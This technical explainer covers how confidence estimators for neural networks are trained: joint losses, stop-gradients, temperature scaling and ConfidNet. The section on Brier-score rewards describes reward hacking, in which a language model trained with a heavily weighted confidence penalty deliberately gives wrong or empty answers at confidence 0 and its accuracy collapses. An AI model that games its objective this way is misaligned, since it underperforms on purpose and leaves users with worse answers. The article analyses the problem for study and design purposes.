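# Keeping confidence estimation out of a predictor's training gradient

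## How a confidence loss can change the predictions it scores

Confidence estimation assigns a model's prediction a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the prediction is correct. An image classifier might label a photograph "heron" with confidence 0.9, and a language model might write "0.6" after its answer to a history question. People use these numbers to decide which predictions to accept and which to check. Developers can build the confidence estimator after the predictor is finished or train both at once. Joint training saves work, but the training signal meant for the confidence estimate can also change the predictions, and under some objectives it rewards the predictor for making errors that are easy to foresee.

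### One network, two losses

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For each batch of examples, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The algorithm then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This applies to every weight the loss depends on, whatever that weight is for.

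In a typical predictor, a large backbone turns the input into features, a list of numbers that summarise it, and a small head turns the features into a prediction. A confidence head is another small module, which usually reads the same features and outputs the confidence. To train everything together, developers minimise a joint loss:

joint loss = task loss + λ × confidence loss

The task loss is high when predictions are wrong, and the confidence loss is high when the confidence poorly forecasts whether a prediction is right. The developers choose λ (lambda), which sets the weight of the confidence loss relative to the task loss.

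Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, used an early version for images. They added a module that predicts the task loss on each image, and used its predictions to pick which unlabelled images people should label next. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) describes a more recent version, a network that predicts turbine emissions and trains a confidence head alongside. The head's target is close to 1 where the network's prediction error is small and falls as the error grows.

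### Two routes into the predictor

A joint loss of this kind can change the predictions through the shared features. The gradient of the confidence loss passes back through the confidence head into the backbone and adjusts it to produce features from which confidence is easier to predict. The prediction head uses the same features, so its output changes too. This change is not necessarily harmful. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), a language model that learned to predict its own confidence partway through its reasoning also came to reason more briefly, at about the same accuracy, although its training target was confidence rather than length.

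The confidence loss can also reach the predictor through the target. The target for a confidence estimate is the predictor's own correctness or loss, both of which depend on the predictor's weights. Training can therefore shrink the gap between forecast and outcome by changing either one. Suppose a head forecasts a task loss of 1.2 for an image and the actual task loss is 0.4. If the confidence loss is the squared difference, 0.64, and λ is 1, the joint loss is 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04. If the predictor gets worse at that image and its task loss rises to 0.7, the joint loss falls to 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95. Gradient descent will move the predictor in that direction unless something blocks it. The forecast also changes during training, so how much worse the predictor gets depends on which of the two adjusts faster.

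In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained image and text classifiers to predict the values of some of their own internal units as well as the class label. Training could change both the predictions and the units being predicted. The networks became simpler, with a narrower spread of weights in the final layer and a lower estimated effective number of parameters. On handwritten digits, this estimate fell further as the researchers gave self-prediction more weight in the loss. Accuracy barely changed in most of the digit networks, but the two smallest failed at classifying digits at the two highest settings. The experiment is evidence that self-prediction can make networks more predictable, but it does not show that it pushes them towards being wrong, because they predicted their internal activity rather than their errors.

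A stop-gradient passes a number forward unchanged but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it, so the training step treats the number as a constant. Its effect depends on where developers put it.

| Stop-gradient on | What the confidence loss can still change |
|---|---|
| neither | the confidence head, and the predictor through both features and target |
| the target only | the confidence head, and the backbone through the features |
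| the features only | the confidence head, and the predictor through the target |
| both | the confidence head alone |

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, used stop-gradients in both places. In the method they started from, a head predicted the classifier's loss, and a stop-gradient made training treat that loss as a fixed target. The head's gradient still entered the backbone, where it conflicted with the classifier's, so they added another stop-gradient between the features and the head. In their earlier image classification runs, Yoo and Kweon let the loss-prediction module's gradient flow into the classifier for the first 120 of 200 epochs (passes through the data), then blocked it.

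If the confidence target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a tiny change in the weights almost never flips it, so ordinary gradient descent gets no useful gradient through the target. Targets that vary smoothly, such as losses and probabilities, do provide one. Reinforcement learning can change the predictions through even a 0-or-1 target. It samples whole responses from a language model, gives each a reward, and makes the tokens (word fragments) of high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward includes a score for the confidence, the answer's tokens also receive credit for that score, and answers that made the confidence easy to get right become more frequent.

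### How confidence is scored

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the observed share of correct predictions: of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number n of predictions in it:

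ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right has an ECE of 0.2. Lower is better, but a model can score a perfect 0 with confidence that is nearly worthless. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a correct prediction gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. A perfect score is 1, and the model that always reports 0.6 scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

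Developers often train confidence estimates with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. At a confidence of 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the prediction is correct and 0.64 if it is incorrect.

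### When a surely wrong answer pays

Let p be the probability that an answer is right and r the confidence that the model reports. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The rule is proper because the term (r − p)² disappears when the report is honest (r = p). The remainder, p(1 − p), does not depend on the report, so *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) drops it as a constant when optimising over reports. This is harmless for a weather forecaster, who has no influence on the rain, but a predictor that trains on the joint loss does influence p. The remainder peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero at both p = 1 and p = 0.

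If only the Brier score counts, a model can do better on a multiple-choice test by deliberately answering wrong than by guessing honestly. The baseline in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is a random guess among four options with a stated confidence of 0.25, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75). A model that picked an option it could rule out and reported confidence 0 would score 0, the best possible score.

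Whether this matters in a joint objective depends on λ. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then subtract λ times the Brier score. (This is the joint loss with its sign reversed, up to a constant, if the task loss is simply 1 for an error.) With honest confidence the expected reward is

p − λp(1 − p)

For λ = 1 the expected reward is p², which rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the reward it calls RLCR, and also shows that the logarithmic score, another proper rule, does not guarantee it. For λ = 3 the expected reward is 3p² − 2p, which is negative for p between 0 and 2/3. If the model's best answer has an even chance of being right, giving it with confidence 0.5 earns −0.25 on average, less than the 0 earned by gibberish with confidence 0.

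| Chance that the answer is right | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 2 | Reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, for any λ above 1, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher than any answer whose chance of being right is between 0 and (λ − 1)/λ. But training moves in small steps, for which the slope of the score curve matters more than its height. The slope turns positive at (λ − 1)/(2λ), half the upper limit of that range. For λ = 3, this is 1/3. Below 1/3, a slightly more accurate answer scores lower, so small steps reduce the chance of being right towards 0. Between 1/3 and 2/3, small steps increase that chance, even though an answer certain to be wrong would score higher.

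A model can always make the jump because, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, even if it cannot raise p on a hard question, it can lower p by any amount by mixing in gibberish. They tested λ = 2, where the threshold is one half, on a small language model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), and compared the result with training on correctness alone. On the mathematics problems of DeepMath-103K, accuracy was between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty, under correctness training, but practically zero with λ = 2. On a version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with some of the source passages removed, λ = 2 reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With λ = 1, accuracy stayed close to the correctness-only level on both datasets. By the end of training under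 rewards that can be gamed this way, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, fit the pattern less well. Accuracy on its hard problems was 32% under correctness training, well below one half, and λ = 2 left it almost unchanged. Perhaps that average combines problems the model nearly always solves with problems it nearly always fails, in which case it would gain little by giving up. The threshold shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but Tan and colleagues leave open when a training run reaches that behaviour.

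At λ = 1, a right answer with confidence 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with confidence 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, warns that this overlap may make learning sensitive to the mix of training data, and tries λ = 1/3. Greater accuracy always raises the reward at λ = 1, but only slightly on hard questions, because the curve p² is nearly flat near p = 0. An improvement from p = 0.1 to p = 0.2 adds 0.03 to the reward when λ is 1, about 0.08 when λ is 1/3, and 0.1 when only correctness counts.

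### Predictable error, interference and poor calibration

The reward for predictable error is only one possible reason for accuracy to fall after developers add a confidence loss. That reward comes from the objective itself. With λ = 3, giving up on a hard enough question scores best under the objective, so a larger network or a better training algorithm would only make the predictor learn to give up more reliably.

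Two losses that are harmless separately can interfere when they share weights, because they can pull those weights in opposite directions and the compromise may be worse at the task. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, define the conflict as a negative inner product between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, which means that a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse. They derive it for an overconfident language model whose more confident responses are also more often correct. Lowering this model's average confidence means making its confident responses rarer, and those responses are disproportionately correct. Their gradient formula treats the accuracy that the confidence must match as fixed, so the conflict arises even though no gradient passes through that target and nothing rewards the model for being wrong.

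Poor calibration can appear without a confidence loss. When Ma and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B for correctness only, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was getting better at mathematics.

A model can be well calibrated even when its loss rewards predictable errors. Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, and it got 63% of HotpotQA answers right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. When they continued training it on the Brier score alone, accuracy and ECE both fell to 0 because the model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Improving calibration also does not by itself remove the incentive to make predictable errors. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* notes that methods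 that adjust confidence after training can improve calibration, but do not resolve a conflict that calibration creates when it is part of the training objective.

### What to ask of a method

Because these problems have different sources, a method can remove one and leave another in place, and the word "separate" in a paper's title is not enough to identify which ones it removes. Methods differ in whether they block the gradient through the features, the gradient through the target, or the credit that an answer's tokens receive for a confidence reward. Afterwards, the predictor and the confidence estimate may still share weights or training data, or developers may use the confidence scores to train the predictor again. A confidence head that cannot change the backbone has to work with features trained for another purpose, while a separate confidence model takes extra resources to train and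 run.

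## Temperature scaling: one number fitted after training

The simplest way to keep a confidence loss out of a predictor's training is to finish that training first. In temperature scaling, developers freeze a trained classifier, then choose one number, the temperature, that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made this a standard remedy for overconfident networks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

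### Dividing the scores by T

The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the temperature T before this step:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. T = 1 leaves the probabilities as they were, a larger T brings them closer together, and a smaller T spreads them apart. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 4 for "heron", 2 for "stork" and 0 for "crane":

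| Class | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heron | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| stork | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| crane | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.67, but the prediction is still "heron", because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits guarantees this.

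Developers choose T on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held out of training. They pick the value with the lowest average log loss. The log loss for an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to its true class. If ten photographs all get the logits above, and seven show herons and three show storks, the average log loss is 0.74 at T = 1 and 0.71 at T = 2. The higher temperature fits better because the classifier was overconfident at 0.87. The search is easy because the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

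The fit can fail if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The log loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, which drives every confidence to 1. A perfect score on a small set may just be luck, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 to guard against this.

### Why the predictor has nothing to gain

Developers fit T after the classifier's weights are frozen, so the fit sends no gradient into the backbone through either the features or the target. The expected Brier score is the sum of p(1 − p) and (r − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and r is the reported confidence. Joint training can lower the first term by making an answer surely wrong. With a frozen classifier, p is fixed for each input, so fitting T can only change the second term, through r. T also never changes the chosen class, so it cannot replace a doubtful answer with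 one that is surely wrong.

The classifier's training usually minimises log loss too, but this does not reward predictable errors. Log loss scores the probability given to the true class, whereas a confidence loss scores a forecast of whether the classifier is correct. A classifier that became reliably wrong would give the true class a low probability, which would raise its log loss.

### How much one number can fix

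Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on image classifiers of the time. It cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

More recent evidence is mixed. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of post-hoc calibrators, which are functions fitted to a frozen model's outputs, in nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data. It measured how often each method beat a rival on the Brier score, and included leaving the model uncalibrated as one of the methods. Leaving the model uncalibrated won less than 20% of its comparisons on image tasks with several classes. It won about half on two-class tabular tasks with older kinds of model, where the best calibrator won only about 60%.

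Several of these calibrators are more flexible than temperature scaling. For two-class problems, Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also correct a bias towards one class. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes, with a fitted weight for every pair of classes. It can easily overfit, and it raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 on the CIFAR-100 network above.

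Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, reduced this problem by penalising the extra weights, more heavily when calibration data are scarce. On 65 tabular datasets, their version of matrix scaling beat every other method they tested on log loss, while temperature scaling was statistically indistinguishable from no calibration. Their version also had the best average result on the multi-class tasks in *CalArena*. They give a theoretical reason to expect one number to fall short: even for a simple classifier on two bell-shaped clusters of data, the right correction can involve the square of the logit. Matrix scaling can change the chosen class, and therefore the accuracy, but like temperature scaling it sends no gradient to the predictor.

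### Calibration error and refinement error

A post-hoc calibrator can remove only part of a model's loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, divide the expected value of any proper scoring rule into two parts:

expected loss = calibration error + refinement error

Refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the model's outputs could achieve. Calibration error is the rest of the loss, which an ideal calibrator would remove. For confidence scored with the Brier score, calibration error is the average of (r − p)² and refinement error is the average of p(1 − p), where r is the reported confidence and p is now the share of correct answers among those with the same r. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and reports 0.6 on the other half and gets 40% right. Its calibration error is 0.025 and its refinement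 error is 0.2. Changing the reports to 0.8 and 0.4 would remove the calibration error, but no function of the two original reports could reduce the refinement error.

Temperature scaling is also limited to the information in the logits. If a sharp photograph and a blurred one produce the same logits, they get the same confidence at every temperature, even if the network's internal features clearly distinguish them. Using that information requires a module that takes the features as input, such as ConfidNet for image classifiers or a probe for language models.

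With three or more classes, temperature scaling can still slightly change the ranking of inputs by confidence. A second photograph with logits 4, 1.4 and 1.4 has confidence 0.871 at T = 1, just above the heron photograph's 0.867. At T = 2 its confidence is 0.647, below the heron's 0.665. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly, but T is not chosen to improve it.

### Choosing when to stop training

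Developers usually save a network after each epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. Calibration error and refinement error are often lowest at different epochs, so this choice is a compromise between them. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. This can make it overconfident on new data while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, where the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse.

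*Rethinking Early Stopping* therefore recommends leaving calibration until the end. After each epoch, developers fit a temperature on the validation data and record the log loss that remains, as an estimate of refinement error. They keep the epoch where this is lowest and then calibrate that network. Berta and colleagues compared this with ordinary stopping, using ten training runs for each network and dataset and applying temperature scaling to the final network in both cases. The averages on CIFAR-100 were:

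| Network | Chosen by | Log loss | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | validation loss | 1.015 | 0.019 | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18 | loss after scaling | 0.983 | 0.016 | 73.0% |
| WideResNet | validation loss | 0.798 | 0.020 | 78.4% |
| WideResNet | loss after scaling | 0.771 | 0.016 | 78.5% |

The log loss fell by about 3% and accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, the new rule raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.6% to 95.1%, but choosing the epoch with the best validation accuracy did equally well. On tabular data, the method helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results were noisier on smaller datasets, and the temperature can overfit a small validation set.

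This procedure lets a calibration step influence which version of the predictor is kept. The score is still the log loss on the true class, so a reliably wrong version would score badly, and the reward for predictable errors does not return. Choosing the version whose confidence best predicts its errors would be riskier, since that could favour a predictor with predictable errors over a more accurate one.

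### Language models after reinforcement learning

Language models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text. Mattei and Loureiro note that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can both damage this calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident.

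Temperature scaling can also rescale confidence that a model writes as text. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* on a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. They converted each written confidence s to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divided by the temperature T and converted back. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 47.9, which turns a written 0.9 into 0.51 and a written 0.99 into 0.52. The model's reports had ranged from 0.5 to 1, and after scaling they all fell between about 0.50 and 0.62.

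The scaled numbers are less overconfident, but they are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because each answer here has only one number and scaling keeps the answers in the same order. If a hospital sent the least confident half of the answers to a doctor, it would send the same half as before. No temperature can move a reported confidence from above 0.5 to below it, even if most answers with that confidence are wrong. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the log-odds.

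### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration data and the later test data come from the same distribution. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the distributions differ. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions for four language models that they describe as aligned with human preferences. They fitted T either on the same kind of questions or on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset.

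| Model | ECE, no scaling | ECE, T from Alpaca | ECE, T from matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single temperature fitted on matching questions calibrated all four models fairly well. A temperature fitted on Alpaca worked about as well for OLMo, helped Mistral a little, and worsened the calibration of the other two.

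Image classifiers have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images barely changed ECE on cloudy ones, from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that post-hoc calibration improved the calibration of recent image models on familiar or mildly corrupted images but sometimes worsened it under severe changes.

Some newer methods vary the temperature by input. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases it on how an input's confidence ranks among the others, and reports lower calibration error under increasingly severe shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes a method that computes a temperature from each input's logits and is fitted using extra images unrelated to the task. Both methods work from the classifier's outputs, so they don't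 recover information found only in its internal features.

Jin and colleagues instead argue for changing the model. Their method, CALM, trains a language model to spread its probabilities more evenly, under a constraint that keeps its task loss low. When they trained on Alpaca and tested on the multiple-choice questions, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on three of the four models, but when the training and test questions matched, temperature scaling did better on all four.

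Training the weights on the calibration objective can also lower accuracy. In the Alpaca test, CALM reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. A variant without the constraint, which alternated between task training and calibration training, reduced ECE to 0.092 and accuracy to 25.8%, about chance level with four options.

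## ConfidNet: a second network trained on a frozen classifier

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a second network that estimates confidence from the features inside a frozen classifier. Temperature scaling, by contrast, uses only the logits. ConfidNet's main purpose is to rank predictions so that wrong ones get lower confidence than right ones.

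### The probability of the true class

The simplest confidence score for a classifier is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. This is its highest probability even when the prediction is wrong, so errors often get high confidence. Corbière and colleagues replaced this score with the true class probability, which is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class.

The true class probability equals the top probability when the prediction is correct and is always lower when it is wrong. The classifier in the temperature example gave a photograph probabilities of 0.87 for "heron", 0.12 for "stork" and 0.02 for "crane". If the bird is a heron, both scores are 0.87, but if it is a stork, the top probability is still 0.87 and the true class probability is 0.12.

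With K classes, the true class probability comes with two guarantees. If it is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2 and none of them can be higher. If it is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong, because the K probabilities average 1/K and the highest cannot be below the average. Between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be either right or wrong, as two of these examples with three classes show:

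| Heron, stork, crane | True class | True class probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | heron | 0.60 | right |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | heron | 0.40 | right |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | stork | 0.40 | wrong |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | stork | 0.30 | wrong |

The ambiguous range widens as the number of classes grows, and for ImageNet's 1,000 classes it runs from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, however, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong predictions. They suggest this is because modern networks are overconfident.

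Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability. Its best estimate is the average over images with the same features. Suppose ten photographs have the same features as the one above, and seven show herons and three show storks. The best estimate is 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.64, although the classifier is right on 70% of them. So even a perfectly trained ConfidNet may not be calibrated, and developers who need the probability that the classifier is correct still have to fit a post-hoc calibrator to its output.

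### Training on frozen features

Corbière and colleagues first train the classifier in the usual way and freeze it. They then add ConfidNet, five fully connected layers that take the features from the classifier's penultimate layer and output a number c between 0 and 1. They train ConfidNet to minimise the average of (c − t)² over the training images, where t is the probability that the frozen classifier assigns to an image's true class.

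Because the classifier is frozen, this loss cannot change it through either the features or the target, so training can only improve the forecast.

### Copying the backbone

The frozen features were learned for classification and may not be the best ones for spotting errors. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's backbone, which they call the encoder, and train the copy together with ConfidNet on the same loss. The original backbone stays frozen and continues to make the predictions and supply the targets. To keep the copy from drifting far from the original, they lower the learning rate and switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training.

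ConfidNet separates confidence estimation from classification by using a copy of the classifier's encoder instead of a stop-gradient. The confidence loss can change every layer of the copy without affecting the classifier's predictions, because the copy isn't used to make them.

Corbière and colleagues measured the benefit mainly with AUPR-Error, the area under a curve that shows how precisely a score picks out errors as it flags more of them. A perfect result is 100. A random score gets roughly the percentage of predictions that are wrong, so results on different datasets are not directly comparable. Training the copy raised AUPR-Error from 43.94 to 45.89 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 72.68 to 73.68 on CIFAR-100.

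These gains are modest, and they require a second copy of the backbone. In a longer version of the work, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) note that the copy doubles the overall computation, but report that the method still predicts failures better than an ensemble of two classifiers. They left out the copy for models that label every pixel of a road scene, because it needed too much memory.

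Neither training stage rewards the classifier for becoming predictable, but later training could if it used the confidence scores. The 2020 paper uses them this way to adapt a road-scene model from video-game images to real ones. ConfidNet selects the predictions that serve as labels for training the next model.

### Too few errors to learn from

ConfidNet beat the classifier's top probability on all the datasets in the 2019 paper. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR-Error was 49.94, compared with 45.36 for the top probability. The largest gain was on MNIST with a multilayer perceptron that had one hidden layer.

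These results depended on which images ConfidNet learned from. Corbière and colleagues normally used the classifier's own training images, but they also tried a held-out 10% of the data, on which the classifier's errors better represent those it makes on new images. The table shows AUPR-Error for both versions. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The ConfidNet figures for the MNIST convolutional network are for a version without the copied backbone.

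| Dataset and classifier | Top probability | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 37.70 | 57.34 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 35.05 | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 73.85 |

When trained on held-out images, ConfidNet scored lower than the top probability in the first three rows. The five-run averages in the 2020 paper show the same pattern. On MNIST with the MLP, for example, ConfidNet scored 59.72 when trained on the training images and 38.22 when trained on held-out images, while the top probability scored 47.25. ConfidNet's input determines the logits, so in principle it could reproduce the top probability exactly. When it does worse, the cause is therefore its training rather than a lack of information.

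The likely cause is a shortage of errors. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes about 60 errors on 6,000 held-out images, which is very few for a five-layer network to learn from. Holding out more images would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier, making it less accurate.

ConfidNet can be trained on the classifier's own training images or on held-out ones. There are more training images, but a classifier that overfits gets nearly all of them right. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images and 65.96% of the held-out ones. At these rates, 45,000 training images contain about 2,000 errors and 5,000 held-out images contain about 1,700. These similar error counts may explain why the choice of images made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. Because the classifier is more accurate on its training images, true class probabilities are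 also higher on them than on new images. A ConfidNet trained on the training images is therefore likely to be overconfident, even if it ranks predictions well.

The choice of target matters more when errors are scarce. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 to classify predictions as right or wrong, AUPR-Error was 47.95, compared with 49.94 when they trained it to predict the true class probability. They suggest the true class probability helps because it also reflects how close the classifier came to the right answer.

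Later studies found that the imbalance between right and wrong predictions was a serious problem. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) followed the ConfidNet recipe on ImageNet, using a ViT as both the classifier and the base of the confidence model. The confidence model had an AUROC of only 0.60. It also flagged none of the classifier's errors as untrustworthy, but this is weaker evidence, because a prediction was flagged only if its confidence was below 1/K, where K is the number of classes (0.001 for ImageNet). By the same rule, it flagged no errors on CIFAR-10 either, even though its AUROC there was 0.92.

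Luo and colleagues blame the fact that most predictions in the training data are correct. They designed a loss that pushes right and wrong predictions further apart, which raised AUROC to 0.74. Their main ImageNet comparison does not include the top probability, but Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured its AUROC at 0.87 and 0.88 for two versions of the same ViT design. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the trained versions may differ.

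Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, had more success by changing the mix of training examples. Their frozen classifier identified the raga, or melodic framework, of recordings of Indian classical music, and made about one error for every eight correct predictions. A confidence head trained on the true class probability without changing the mix had an AUPR-Error of 25.35, far below the 50.59 of the classifier's top probability. Including about 20 errors in each training batch of 64 examples raised the head's AUPR-Error to 83.13.

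They then changed the target as well. It is 1 for every correct prediction, and for an error it is

true class probability / (top probability + true class probability + α)

where α is a number that developers choose. An error's target is always below 1/(2(1 + α)), so the ambiguous range disappears however many classes there are. With α = 1/12, the limit is about 0.46. This raised AUPR-Error to 95.96.

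The improvement did not carry over to a second collection of recordings, where the head scored 40.16, compared with 60.39 for the top probability. After Singh and colleagues retrained the head on 5% of the new collection's labelled training samples, it scored 97.90. A confidence head can therefore overfit to one dataset's errors even when the classifier is frozen.

### Joint training with hints

A year before ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained a classifier and its confidence together in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. Their main goal was to detect inputs unlike the training data. They added a confidence branch that reads the same features as the prediction head and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, c controls how much of the correct answer the method mixes into the prediction:

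blended probability = c × predicted probability + (1 − c) × true label

The true label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

−ln(blended probability of the true class) − λ ln(c)

DeVries and Taylor compare this to a test on which students can get hints for a small penalty. As the confidence c falls, the hint gets bigger and so does the penalty, which is the second term of the loss. A network gets the lowest loss by lowering c only where it would otherwise do badly, so c becomes a measure of confidence without being given a target.

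Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, and λ is 0.5. With c = 1 there is no hint, and the loss is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. With c = 0.5 the blended probability is 0.6, and the hint lowers the loss to 0.51 + 0.35 = 0.86.

The hint also weakens the training signal from the image. Without the hint, a small increase in the predicted probability of the correct class lowers the loss at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5. With c = 0.5, the rate is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, one sixth as much. The method reduces the reward for improving on the images that the classifier finds hardest. It never directly rewards a wrong answer, as an overweighted Brier score can, because a higher probability for the correct class still lowers the loss at any c above 0.

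DeVries and Taylor saw this happen in their experiments, where networks sometimes relied on hints about the label instead of learning complex boundaries between classes. They therefore gave hints on only half of each batch, so that the classifier still received the full training gradient from the rest. Also, c often drifted to 1 for every image, which they prevented by adjusting λ during training to keep the confidence penalty near a fixed budget.

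Large networks learned to classify every training image correctly, which left the confidence branch no errors to learn from. The branch then began to give low confidence to easy images. Heavy data augmentation, which crops, flips and partly masks the images, kept some of them difficult.

With all these measures in place, test error on CIFAR-10 rose slightly for all three networks tested, for example from 4.17% to 4.39%. On SVHN it fell slightly for all three, for example from 2.89% to 2.77%. The coupling did little damage to accuracy here, but only with safeguards that ConfidNet's frozen classifier does not need.

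### Later comparisons with the top probability

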